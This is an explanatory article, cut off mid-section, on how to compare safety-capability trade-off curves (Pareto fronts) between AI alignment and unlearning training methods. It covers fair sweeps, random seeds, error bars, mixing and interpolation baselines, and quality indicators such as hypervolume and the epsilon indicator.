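# How to compare safety and capability trade-off curves between training methods

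## Trade-off curves in alignment research and how they are compared now

A trade-off curve in AI alignment research plots how much capability a model loses for a gain in safety. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of its practical work is on training methods for language models, and these methods often reduce capability. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may begin to refuse harmless ones, and a model that unlearns hazardous biology may lose some ordinary biology too. The size of the loss depends on how strongly the developer applies the method. To produce a curve, the developer trains several models, applying the method more strongly each time, and plots each model's measured safety against its measured capability.

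Researchers who propose a new method often support it with such a plot and claim that it improves the Pareto frontier. The frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of models for which no alternative does better on one axis without doing worse on the other. The wording of the claim varies. In the research post *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) credit two methods with "pushing the Pareto frontier out the furthest". In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) claim "the strongest forgetting-utility trade-off" for a method that makes models forget chosen text. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) write of "a superior boundary that envelops all baselines".

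Such a sentence describes the models in the plot, which a reader can check by eye. It also implies that other people who train with the method should get better combinations than with the rival. The result is useful because of this second claim, but one set of points per method is weak evidence for it, because training involves chance. The random seed is a number that sets, among other things, the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. With another seed, the same method on the same data gives a model with somewhat different behavior and scores, and so a different plot.

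### Points, dominance and fronts

An objective is a quantity on one axis of the trade-off, such as the rate of safe responses or the accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). Higher is better unless stated otherwise. If researchers want a quantity to be low, such as how much of a deleted text a model retains, they can flip its sign so that higher is better.

A plot might show the rate of safe responses on the horizontal axis and benchmark accuracy on the vertical axis. A developer trains three models with method A, which penalizes unsafe answers, and sets the penalty weight to low, medium and high. The low weight gives 60% safe responses and 70% accuracy, the medium weight 75% and 66%, and the high weight 74% and 60%. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, so the medium model dominates the high one. Neither the low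 nor the medium model dominates the other, because the low one is more accurate and the medium one is safer.

A method's front is the set of its points that none of its other points dominate. Method A's front contains the low and medium models but not the high one. Authors usually join a front's points with a line, but the parts of the line between points don't represent trained models.

The knob is the setting that the developer varies to move along the trade-off, here the penalty weight. A run is a full, independent sweep of the knob with a fresh training seed, which produces one complete front. Many authors use "run" for the training of a single model, but here it refers to a whole front because claims about fronts need to be supported by repeated fronts. The three models of method A make up one run. Training all three again with a new seed would be a second run, in which the medium model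 may come out at 72% and 67%.

In the same example, a method B produces two models, one 68% safe and 69% accurate, the other 80% safe and 58% accurate. No model from either method dominates a model from the other. A developer who needs at least 65% safe responses gets more accuracy from B (69% against 66%), while one who needs at least 75% gets more from A (66% against 58%). Whether B "improves the frontier" therefore depends on the level of safety required.

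### How a front arises in practice

Researchers most often trace a trade-off curve by varying a weight in the training objective. Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that teaches a skill but damages behavior elsewhere, and tried to keep the skill without the damage. One of their remedies penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's output probabilities drift from the original model's, on a small set of well-behaved examples. A heavier penalty holds the model closer to its old behavior and slows the learning of the skill. Shkabrii and colleagues use a weight with the opposite effect. At zero the model is unchanged, and larger values make it forget more. Some methods have no such weight. Gradient ascent, which unlearns a text by training the model to find that text less likely, has only a learning rate (the size of each training step), so researchers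 have to vary that instead.

When several objectives each have their own reward, researchers can trace a trade-off curve by varying a preference weight. Tan and colleagues give one reward, for instance helpfulness, a weight of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9 and give the other reward the remainder. Their method uses the weights in the training objective, so each of the six points needs a separate training run. Among their baselines, Rewarded Soups instead interpolates between models that were each trained on a single reward, and Rewards in Context puts the desired reward levels into the prompt.

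Other settings are applied after training. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) find features inside a model that respond to a person it should forget, and subtract them while the model generates an answer. They multiply the subtraction by a factor called the intervention strength. Changing this factor requires no further training, so they can run an adaptive search that keeps testing new strengths in the range where the model's forgetting changes fastest.

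A developer can also get a front from a single training run, without a sweep, by saving copies of the model (checkpoints) at intervals and scoring each one. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) draws fronts through six checkpoints per method. Some algorithms produce a whole set of models at once. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) keeps a population of 32 small add-on weight sets for one language model, mutates and recombines them over 50 generations, and stores the best one found in each region of the objective space.

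These sources of points differ in the resources they require and in how much independent evidence they provide. Six checkpoints from one training run share its data order and other random factors, so if the run happened to go well, all six sit high in the plot. The same holds for a curve traced by increasing the strength of one intervention. Such a dense, smooth curve can look like plenty of data even though all its points reflect a single random draw.

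### Six recent comparisons

The six works named so far, one from 2025 and five from 2026, are useful examples because they differ widely in how they build and report fronts. They are not a survey of the field, so they don't show how common each practice is.

| Work | Objectives | Points per front | Trainings or runs behind it | Summary of the front | What the stated spread covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
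| Azarbal and colleagues | Skill learned; good behavior elsewhere | A curve per method, a single point for one | Six seeds in one of two experiments | None, judged by eye | 95% intervals over seeds, in an appendix |
| Tan and colleagues | Pairs of rewards, such as helpful and harmless | Six preference weights | No seed count in the main text | Hypervolume and three other indicators | Individual test answers, at one weight |
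| Shkabrii and colleagues | Forgetting; remaining utility | All settings tried, about 2,400 over all methods and benchmarks | One shared seed | Area under the front | None for the fronts |
| Zehavi and colleagues | Forgetting; remaining utility | Adaptive search over strengths | Five fine-tuning seeds | None, mean curve judged by eye | Variation over the five seeds |
| Guo and colleagues | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty | About 187 stored models | 30 runs | Hypervolume, next to other measures | Variation over runs, but not for hypervolume |
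| Chen and Shen | Change in a target value; disturbance of other values | Six checkpoints | One training per method | None, a list of undominated checkpoints | None for the checkpoints |

Hypervolume, which two of the six report, is the area or volume that a front dominates, measured from a fixed bad corner.

Comparing whole fronts improves on older practice. Shkabrii and colleagues point out that comparisons of unlearning methods typically use one checkpoint per method, and that the rule for picking this checkpoint can change which method comes out best. They therefore used roughly 2,000 GPU-hours to search over the settings of seven methods. They widened each method's ranges until the results ran from a nearly unchanged model to one that had reached the target level of forgetting, and added intermediate values where the results changed abruptly. This treats the rival methods more fairly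 than using their published defaults would.

It also leaves the methods with different numbers of attempts. Gradient ascent has one setting to vary, while SimNPO, another baseline, has three in its loss function besides the learning rate. An extra point can extend a front but never shrink it, so a method with more attempts has an advantage unrelated to its quality. Shkabrii and colleagues fixed the budget on only one benchmark, at nine training runs per method. In that benchmark, models must forget random noise that an earlier team had injected during pretraining. Shkabrii and colleagues scored a checkpoint every 25 steps and counted each one as a point. Judging by their timings, a run lasted about 200 steps, so each method had roughly 70 points.

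Other comparisons in the sample are unequal in different ways. Zehavi and colleagues state in their main text that every method got 25 tuning trials, but their appendix lists 20 for the two baselines that retrain the model's weights. Guo and colleagues held compute equal, at 48 GPU-hours, but their algorithm produces a large archive of models, while a standard preference-training method produces one. The standard methods have no front, and the table shows a dash for their hypervolume. In the sycophancy experiment of Azarbal and colleagues, gradient projection, which removes from each training step the part that would affect the alignment examples, has the best position on the plot. It appears as a single point because it has no obvious setting to vary. The post leaves two other methods out of some or all of its plots because they performed poorly.

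### Turning a front into a verdict

Half of the papers in the sample use a number to rank the fronts. Tan and colleagues report a hypervolume 31.7% higher than that of Rewards in Context on one dataset. They measure hypervolume from the worst values observed across all their experiments, so the percentage depends partly on how badly the worst model did, whichever method produced it.

Shkabrii and colleagues rescale both axes before taking the area. Forgetting runs from 0 for the original model to 1 at the target, and utility is a fraction of the original model's, with both capped at 1. Their method averages 0.95 and the best baseline 0.90. On TOFU, a benchmark in which models must forget invented authors, two baselines have more utility than the original model because they keep training on data that also appears in the utility test. The cap discards that surplus. Shkabrii and colleagues argue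 that whether such extra training is desirable is debatable, and they follow an established benchmark, but a reader who values the surplus would score these baselines higher. Their summary chart uses another scale, which sets the best method on each benchmark to 1 and the worst to 0, so a gap of 0.01 between best and worst looks the same as a gap of 0.5.

When trade-off curves are compared by eye instead of with a number, even the researchers who produced them can misread them. Chen and Shen compare two ways of training a model to give less weight to power, one of the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The two objectives are the gain on the target value and a "tax", which is low when the other values do not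 shift along with it. Chen and Shen write that supervised fine-tuning attains higher gain. But in their list of the twelve checkpoints, the best gain is 0.029 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.125 for DPO. Four of the six fine-tuning checkpoints have a negative gain, and one of these is still on the Pareto front because its tax of 0.099 is the lowest of all twelve.

In the same list, a small difference in tax can decide whether a checkpoint is on the front. DPO checkpoints 120 and 240 are both on it, and the later one has 0.005 more gain and 0.005 more tax. If its tax were 0.006 lower, it would dominate the earlier checkpoint, which would then drop off the front. Chen and Shen report standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02 for the tax in their prompting experiments, which involve no training. These are only a rough guide to the noise in the checkpoints, but they are two to four times the 0.005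 difference in tax.

### What the error bars cover

In this sample, a ± sign often does not show how far the result might move if the authors repeated the work, though readers may assume it does.

Tan and colleagues report an average score of 7.49 ± 2.53 for their method and 7.03 ± 2.75 for a strong rival, using an AI judge that rates helpfulness and harmlessness from 0 to 10. In their caption, they attribute the spread to variation across test instances, with some answers scoring high and others low. Their method's helpfulness scores average 5.71 with a standard deviation of 1.98, and its harmlessness scores average 9.28 with a standard deviation of 1.58. Pooling the two sets gives the reported standard deviation of 2.53, but half of the pooled variance comes from the distance between the two averages. That distance reflects a difference between the two rating scales and has no bearing on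 how certain the result is.

With 500 judged answers, the choice of prompts adds an uncertainty of under 0.1 to the 7.49, far less than the ± implies. Neither figure measures how much retraining the model would change the score. The 7.49 also describes only one point, the model with equal preference weights. The hypervolume is the number relevant to the claim about the frontier, but the text reports it as a percentage with no spread.

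Zehavi and colleagues come closer to the evidence needed for the claim. They repeated the pipeline five times for each of three small language models. Each time, they fine-tuned a fresh starting model, applied every unlearning method to it, and traced the curves, which they then averaged at matching levels of forgetting. The runs differ in the starting model's seed, slightly in its training length, and in the sample of data to be retained. The researchers describe the error bars as covering the full pipeline, but they fixed the seeds of the unlearning step and of the feature extractor that their own method trains at 0 throughout. The error bars therefore reflect the effect of changing the starting model but leave out most of the variation from the methods' own randomness, which a user would also face.

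Guo and colleagues, whose methods come from evolutionary computation, are the only ones in the sample to follow that field's statistical customs. They ran every method 30 times and report medians, rank-based significance tests and effect sizes. Their main result is that the evolved models satisfy 82.5% of 50 clusters of prompts, against 70.0% for the best gradient-based baseline (p < 0.001). This is the strongest evidence in the sample that a result is not due to chance. The tests cover this percentage, the diversity of the responses, and benchmark scores. The hypervolumes appear in the same table without significance marks or ranges. They are 0.84 for the new method and 0.82 for SMS-EMOA, an older algorithm that selects by hypervolume. A second table gives the new method's value as 0.849, which would round to 0.85, so the gap could be 0.02 or 0.03. The main text does not state the reference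 point, the corner from which hypervolume is measured.

In their sycophancy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a small model to compute greatest common divisors from examples in which the user is always right, and the model also learned to agree with wrong answers. The 95% intervals over six training seeds were wide, even for plain training without any remedy, so the authors urge caution. The post shows these intervals only in an appendix. In their other experiment, a model learns to give bad medical advice but should stay well-behaved elsewhere. The bad advice stands in for any behavior that developers want in only one domain. They found little variation between training runs in this experiment. They also cite an independent finding on the same data that the divergence penalty works better than mixing good examples into the training set. The agreement between two teams supports that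 one comparison better than the shape of any curve does.

Shkabrii and colleagues trained all the models behind their fronts with the same seed, although they used three seeds for several side experiments, including a test on a 70-billion-parameter model. Repeating the roughly 2,400 settings would have taken a lot of compute. With only one run per setting, some of the hundreds of settings will score well by luck, and these are the most likely to end up on the front because it keeps only the best-looking points. On two of the benchmarks, which cover books and news articles, the forgetting and utility scores each rest on a separate set of 100 questions, which leaves them sensitive to luck. Zehavi and colleagues guard against part of this problem by fixing the winning settings from their search and rerunning the pipeline, so the reported curves come from new training runs.

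### Four ways to go wrong

A comparison between the fronts of two methods can fail in any of these ways, and a single plot may suffer from all of them:

1. Unequal entries. One method gets more settings, more checkpoints or more careful tuning, and the extra attempts push its front outward.
2. An arbitrary summary. The ranking depends on a reference point, a cap or a scale that the authors could reasonably have chosen otherwise.
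3. Unmeasured chance. The authors produce each front once, or give a spread that covers something other than a new run.
4. Selection on noise. The front keeps the points with the luckiest scores, and the authors report those same scores as the method's performance.

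## Giving each method a fair set of runs

The fronts of two equally good methods should differ only by chance. But they can also differ because one method starts from a better model, trains on more data or gets more attempts, and a reader of the plot may mistake that gap for a difference in quality.

### What has to match

A method's front depends partly on the abilities of the model that training started from. Suppose two methods both lose 4 points of accuracy for every 15 points of safety they gain. If one starts from a model with 73% accuracy and the other from an equally safe model with 70%, the first method's front will be 3 points higher at every level of safety. Researchers have this problem when they copy a rival method's scores from its original paper and that paper started from a different model.

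Methods also differ in the training data they need. Some unlearning methods train only on the text to forget. Others also train on retain data, text whose content the model should keep, which helps protect capability. *CALIBURN* (2026) therefore claims the best balance only among methods that use no retain data. It also adds a penalty based on retain data to two baselines that normally use none, gradient ascent and a more stable related method called negative preference optimization (NPO), to estimate how well they could do with such data. A method gains a further advantage if its retain data overlaps with the capability test, as happened with two baselines of Shkabrii and colleagues on TOFU.

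Unequal compute can create a gap in the same way. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) try to remove capabilities so that fine-tuning cannot easily restore them. They unlearn the capability, damage the model's weights with noise, and train the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. On two synthetic tasks they report "a new Pareto frontier" over methods that only fine-tune. At its strongest setting, their method needs 60–80% of the compute of training a model from scratch, far more than fine-tuning does. In a more realistic test on WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons, the imitation step used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining, and other methods reached a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little in this test. If so, the gain on the synthetic tasks depended on compute that the other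 methods did not have. The experiment doesn't show whether extra compute would have helped those methods too.

A method tried at more knob settings has an advantage even when every score is exact. Suppose each setting of either method produces a model drawn at random from the same pool of possible results, and one method gets nine settings while the other gets three. The safest of the twelve models is equally likely to be any of them, so there is a three in four chance that it came from the method with nine settings. The same is true of the most accurate model, and of the best model under any fixed weighting of safety against accuracy. Noisy scores add to the advantage, because a larger sweep has more chances of a lucky score.

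The range and spacing of the settings also affect the front. For example, suppose one method produces three models: one with 60% safety and 70% accuracy, one with 70% safety and 66% accuracy, and one with 80% safety and 60% accuracy. A developer who needs at least 65% safety gets 66% accuracy, but only 60% accuracy if the middle setting wasn't run. Without the strongest setting, the method appears unable to exceed 70% safety. A fair sweep therefore covers each method's full range, as the one by Shkabrii and colleagues did. The setting values will differ between methods, since a penalty weight of 1 in one method has no relation to a weight of 1 in another.

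Tuning effort goes into the settings other than the knob, such as the batch size. Fixing these at the same values for every method can favor whichever method the values happen to suit. One benchmark of fairness methods fixed them this way and found that a method called HSIC gave the best trade-off. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reused the benchmark's code but also varied the batch size, learning rate and model architecture. On the dataset they studied most closely, two other methods then did as well as HSIC or better under some settings. With a large batch and a high learning rate, most of the strong methods failed to converge, while two that had not stood out before gave good fairness scores. When Ganesh and colleagues searched over all these settings and kept each method's front, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset.

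Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is a better rule, though it does not guarantee equal coverage. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) allots 27 trials to each of eight unlearning methods. For NPO, these cover three values for each of three settings, whereas a method with one setting could try 27 values of it. The paper's appendix also lists only 20 combinations for two of the simpler methods.

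Counting intermediate checkpoints also gives a method more candidates for the front. Five settings with ten saved checkpoints each give 50 candidates, compared with five if only the final models count. The 50 are not independent, so they help less than 50 separate runs would, but they still give the method an advantage. Counting them is legitimate because a developer can stop training early. The comparison is fair if the same rule applies to every method, with checkpoints at the same intervals.

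*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises researchers to compare against the strongest reasonable alternative and to commit to the conditions they will test before seeing any results. For a trade-off curve, this means fixing every method's starting model, data, compute, knob range and number of trials in advance. Otherwise, researchers may be tempted to add a few settings wherever the new method's front looks weak.

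### A precedent from algorithmic fairness

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have already faced this problem on a large scale. They study classifiers that inform decisions about people and often make more errors for some demographic groups than for others. The two objectives are accuracy and equal error rates. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro analyzed a simple remedy called postprocessing, which leaves the trained classifier unchanged and sets a separate cutoff on its risk score for each group so that the error rates match. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it, usually by changing the training data or the training algorithm.

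Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested such claims and identified two confounders in the earlier comparisons. First, papers compared methods built on different underlying classifiers, so a better classifier could be mistaken for a better fairness method. Second, researchers usually applied postprocessing to equalize error rates exactly, while the newer methods equalized them only approximately. A method that allows error rates to differ by 5 percentage points between groups can keep more accuracy than one that allows no difference.

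Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the most accurate cutoffs for any tolerated gap. Postprocessing then gives a whole trade-off curve instead of a single point, so methods can be compared at the same gap. They also introduced "unprocessing" to separate the fairness method from the underlying classifier. Unprocessing takes a model trained with a fairness method, drops the fairness requirement, and chooses the group cutoffs that maximize accuracy. Suppose model A has 80% accuracy and a gap of 30 points, while model B, trained for fairness, has 77% accuracy and a gap of 5 points. Neither is better on both measures. If B reaches only 79% after unprocessing, A has the better risk scores, and one would expect A with suitable cutoffs to match or beat B at a gap of 5 points.

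The experiment covered 11 tasks on 6 datasets. Five tasks used US census data with four racial groups, five repeated these with only the two largest groups, and one used a medical survey. For each task, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, using 20 algorithms with 50 random configurations each, for 11,000 models in all. They counted each pairing of a learning algorithm with a fairness method as a separate algorithm. They unprocessed every model, picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data, and traced its postprocessing front by changing the permitted gap one percentage point at a time. Then they scored all the models on separate test data.

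On every task, the front from this single model matched or dominated all the other models, within 95% confidence intervals, so adjusting the outputs of the most accurate model could reach any Pareto-optimal trade-off in the experiment. Hardt helped develop the method, but each rival algorithm had 50 models from which to build its front, and the code and detailed results are public.

On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model came from a fairness method rather than ordinary training. The fairness method had evidently produced better risk scores. Cruz and Hardt give compute as one possible reason for such gains, since some fairness methods take much longer to train, in one case about ten times as long as the base algorithm.

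### What carries over to language models

Both confounders have counterparts in alignment research. Two safety methods may start from different models, and one may be tuned to refuse nearly all dangerous requests while the other is tuned to refuse 90%. The same remedy applies, which is to start both methods from the same model, compare them at equal levels of safety, and include a low-compute adjustment of the best available model among the baselines.

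The finding that postprocessing is enough may not transfer to language models. It agrees with a theorem that postprocessing is close to optimal if the classifier's risk scores are close to the best possible predictions. Standard algorithms probably predict about that well on tables of census data, but Cruz and Hardt did not test text or images. A language model writes free text, and no cutoff turns an unsafe answer into a safe one. The nearest equivalent is a filter that scores each request for danger and blocks those above a cutoff, which a developer can change without retraining. Unprocessing has no exact equivalent, because moving a cutoff does not undo safety training.

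The simple adjustment may also be unavailable to the people who need it. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) point out in *ABCFair* that some postprocessing methods need a person's sensitive attributes for every prediction, which is often infeasible. Similarly, a developer who releases a model's weights can't rely on a filter, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it. A training method can then be worth using even if a filter has a better trade-off curve.

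### Mixing two models

A baseline that needs no training at all is to answer each query with model 1 with probability p and with model 2 otherwise. On any one query, the expected score is p times the score of model 1 plus (1 − p) times the score of model 2. Averaging over all queries keeps this form. If the models have safety S₁ and S₂ and capability C₁ and C₂, the mixture has

safety = pS₁ + (1 − p)S₂ and capability = pC₁ + (1 − p)C₂.

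Because the same p appears in both formulas, the mixture lies on the straight line between the two models, and moving p from 0 to 1 covers the whole line. An even mix of a model at (safety 0.80, capability 0.66) and one at (0.95, 0.50) gives (0.875, 0.58).

A trade-off claim should compare the new method with the straight lines between the baseline's points as well as with the points themselves. For objectives that are averages over queries, a developer could deploy a system at any point on such a line. Suppose the new method produces a model at (0.87, 0.57). Neither of the two older models dominates that point, so it joins the front if only individual models are plotted, but the even mix of the older models dominates it.

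One of the two models can be a program that refuses everything, which has a safe-response rate of 1 and a capability of 0. Suppose the other is the original model before safety training, with a safety of 0.60 and a capability of 0.70. Mixing the two equally gives a safety of 0.80 and a capability of 0.35. A safety method that falls below the line between these two models does worse than refusing at random. Defrance and colleagues describe a similar lower bound in Fairea, an older fairness benchmark that flips a classifier's decisions at random to mark the worst possible trade-off.

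The argument fails when safety means the worst case. Suppose model 1 always fulfills a dangerous request and model 2 always refuses it. An even mix fulfills it half the time, so its average safety score on that request is halfway between the two models' scores. But an attacker who asks ten times has a 99.9% chance of reaching model 1 at least once. The developer could make the choice of model depend on the exact wording of the query, but the attacker could then rephrase it. If the safety standard is that no request of a certain kind may ever succeed, the mixture fails wherever either model fails, so it can be no safer than the less safe model.

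Mixing is also a poor way to handle some deletion requests, because a system that keeps the original model still contains the data. It requires no extra training, but the developer has to host both models.

### Interpolating between weights

A second low-compute baseline blends the weights of two models into one. The blend is (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where θ₀ is the weights before safety training, θ is the weights after it, and α is between 0 and 1. Each value of α gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. Because a network's outputs are not proportional to its weights, the blended model can fall above or below the straight line between the two endpoints, so it has to be evaluated directly.

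The early evidence comes from work on the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities when developers train a model on human preferences. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to be more helpful and harmless, as scored by a reward model. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily declined, while common-sense question answering first improved and then declined. They compared several remedies, including early stopping, penalties on changes to the weights, training only a small add-on, and distillation from the earlier model. Simple interpolation gave a better front than nearly all of them. It also beat replaying pretraining data on two of three types of benchmark, even with up to four times as much replayed data as preference data.

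More recent unlearning research uses interpolation as a measuring tool. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, blended the model from before unlearning with the model from after it, for each of four unlearning methods. Forgetting and retention both changed smoothly, and mostly in one direction, as the blending weight α changed. Changing a method's own settings had more erratic effects and required new training each time.

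These results make interpolation a hard baseline to beat. A developer has little reason to retrain with a new method unless its front rises above the one obtained by interpolating between the original model and an existing safety-trained model. The evidence comes from average scores on models of at most 7 billion parameters. Like the results for mixing, it is weak evidence about the worst case.

### One configuration per method

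If you compare one configuration per method instead of the full front, the rule for choosing that configuration can determine which method wins. For methods A and B from the previous section, choosing the safest model with at least 65% accuracy favors A, but raising the minimum to 68% favors B.

The effect can be large, as in the unlearning benchmark by Dorna and colleagues. For each method, they picked the checkpoint with the highest harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, which is low if either score is low. For the final ranking, they added a privacy score, which is high when tests for traces of the deleted data give the same results on the unlearned model as on a model never trained on that data. Their appendix ranks the same checkpoints without the privacy score.

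| Method | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall, with privacy | Overall, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
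| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the text to forget with ordinary training on retain data, moves from last place to first when privacy is removed from the ranking. SimNPO falls from first to sixth. GradDiff scores 0.97 on forgetting, while a model that never saw the deleted text scores only 0.31. This gap is a sign of excessive forgetting, which lowers the privacy score. The selection rule probably contributed to GradDiff's last place because it favored checkpoints with this excess. A milder GradDiff checkpoint might have ranked higher. Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the selection because measuring it requires a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have.

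Wang and colleagues propose a more principled rule. They blend each unlearned model with the original, giving the unlearned model the largest weight α that still preserves a set share of the original's performance on other data. With retention roughly equal, they compare only how much of the target text each model can still reproduce. Some older methods do better under this rule than their reputation suggests. When a 7-billion-parameter model had to forget 10% of TOFU's invented authors, the score for remaining memorization (lower is better) was 0.10 for GradDiff, 0.37 for NPO and 0.75 for RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representations of the target text. With 5% to forget, however, the order of GradDiff and NPO reversed, with NPO scoring 0.11 and GradDiff 0.34.

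The matching is only approximate. In the 5% case, retention still ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 across methods, compared with 0.83 for the original model. The rule also ranks each method in combination with interpolation, which is appropriate if developers would interpolate too. It compares the methods at only one level of retention, and a different level might favor another method. *GRU* (2025) reduces this problem by repeating the comparison at 85%, 90% and 95% of the original performance. Adding GRU to gradient ascent and NPO helped at all three levels, so the result is less likely to depend on a convenient choice of target.

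## When one front beats another, and what a single score can say

Suppose two methods start from the same model, use the same data and get the same number of trials, and each produces one front. If the fronts cross, each method is ahead at some levels of safety. The rest of this section uses two such fronts, which replace the A and B of the earlier examples:

A = {(0.60, 0.70), (0.80, 0.66), (0.95, 0.50)}

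B = {(0.75, 0.69), (0.88, 0.66)}

Each pair lists safety, then capability. B is ahead in the middle, where its model at (0.88, 0.66) dominates A's at (0.80, 0.66). A extends further at both ends because it has the safest and the most capable of the five models.

### Five relations between fronts

*Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) sets out several ways to extend dominance from single points to whole fronts. The table lists these relations between a front X and a front Y, and gives an example of a front that has each relation to B.

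| Relation of X to Y | Condition | Example of X when Y is B |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly dominates | For every point of Y, X has one that is higher on both objectives | (0.76, 0.70), (0.89, 0.67) |
| Dominates | For every point of Y, X has one that dominates it | (0.76, 0.69), (0.89, 0.66) |
| Better | For every point of Y, X has one at least as good on both objectives, and X differs from Y | (0.75, 0.69), (0.88, 0.66), (0.95, 0.50) |
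| Weakly dominates | As for "better", but X and Y may be the same front | B itself |
| Incomparable | Neither front weakly dominates the other | A |

Each of the first three relations implies the one below it. "Better" is the natural standard for claiming that one front improves on another. "Dominates" is too strict, because a front that keeps every model of B and adds a safer one would not dominate B. Tan and colleagues claim that their front is better than each baseline's in this sense when they write that their boundary "envelops all baselines".

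The standard is hard to meet. To be better than A, front B would need a model with at least 95% safety and 50% capability, and another with at least 60% safety and 70% capability. If one front is behind everywhere except for a single extreme model, that model is enough to make the two fronts incomparable. Li, Chen and Yao (2020) therefore expect the relation to leave many pairs of fronts unranked (*How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*). Researchers then turn to quality indicators, which always give a number.

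These relations also hold only between two observed fronts. Zitzler and colleagues assume one run per method and set aside variation between runs. If X is better than Y in one run, the order may change with new seeds.

### Why no set of scores is enough

Most indicators score each front separately, and the author then compares the scores. Any two scores are either ordered or tied, but dominance leaves A and B unordered, so a single score per front cannot reproduce the dominance relation. A researcher could use several scores, such as closeness to the ideal and spread, and call X better than Y if it scores better on both, but this may not solve the problem.

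Zitzler and colleagues proved that, with two or more objectives on a continuous scale, no finite list of scores computed separately for each front can determine exactly when front X is better than front Y, whatever rule combines the scores.

The proof starts from a falling line on which safety and capability always add up to 1. No point on this line beats another, because the safer of any two is less capable. Any set of points from the line is therefore a valid front, and different sets are different fronts.

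Suppose two such fronts, X and Y, have identical scores. Both have at least two points, and X contains a point z that Y lacks. X is better than the front that consists of z alone, because X has z and at least one other point. A correct rule must return "yes" when it compares X with z. But the rule uses only the scores, and Y has the same scores as X, so it must also return "yes" for Y, which is wrong because no point of Y is at least as good as z. A correct rule therefore requires a different list of scores for every front.

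There are more possible fronts than possible lists of scores. By a theorem of Georg Cantor, a line has more sets of points than it has points, and a list of, say, five real numbers has only as many possible values as a line has points. Some different fronts must therefore share all their scores, and the rule fails for them.

This proof relies on fronts with infinitely many points, but in practice people train only finitely many models. If every front has at most a fixed number of points, one number can store all of a front's points by interleaving the digits of their coordinates. For example, a single model at (0.75, 0.69) becomes 0.7659. A rule can then recover both fronts from their numbers and compare them directly. But the number only encodes the front, so a higher value does not mean a better front.

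A second theorem covers numbers that do behave like scores, in the sense that X weakly dominates Y exactly when X is at least as high on every score. This takes at least as many scores as there are objectives, even when each front has only one model. For example, one score is not enough for two objectives. Neither of the models (0.60, 0.70) and (0.75, 0.69) weakly dominates the other, but one of them must score at least as high as the other, which would wrongly imply that it does.

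### What a higher score still shows

An indicator is Pareto-compliant if it gives one front a higher score than another whenever the first front is better. It is weakly compliant if it never gives the better front a lower score but may give the two a tie. With either kind, a higher score for X rules out Y being better than X, but X may be better than Y or the two may be incomparable.

Tan and colleagues report a higher hypervolume than Rewards in Context. This means the Rewards in Context front does not dominate theirs, but it doesn't show that their front dominates the other. To show that, they would need to compare the points on the two fronts.

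Full and weak compliance differ only when two fronts get the same score. One front may still be better than the other if the indicator is weakly compliant, but not if it is fully compliant.

If an indicator is not even weakly compliant, a higher score supports no conclusion about dominance. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2002), in an earlier version of their paper, classified 22 indicators that score one front at a time and put 13 in this group. These 13 include a count of the points on the front and measures of how evenly the points are spaced. A front can have many evenly spaced points and still be worse everywhere than a front with only three points.

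### Scores for pairs of fronts

The first theorem doesn't apply to an indicator that takes both fronts as input, because it can compare every model on one front with every model on the other. But comparing seven methods this way takes 42 numbers, two for each pair, instead of seven.

Comparing two fronts requires a score in each direction, A against B and B against A. If we instead subtract B's individual score from A's, reversing the order only flips the sign of the difference. If that difference is positive exactly when the first front is better, it must be zero whenever neither front is better, so it cannot distinguish incomparable fronts from identical ones.

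The additive epsilon indicator measures how much a front would have to improve to match another. For objectives where higher is better,

ε(X, Y) = max over y in Y of min over x in X of max(y₁ − x₁, y₂ − x₂).

For each model y in Y, one finds the model in X that comes closest to matching y on both objectives and records the larger of that model's two shortfalls. The indicator ε(X, Y) is the largest shortfall recorded over all of Y. It is the smallest amount that, added to both coordinates of every model in X, makes X weakly dominate Y.

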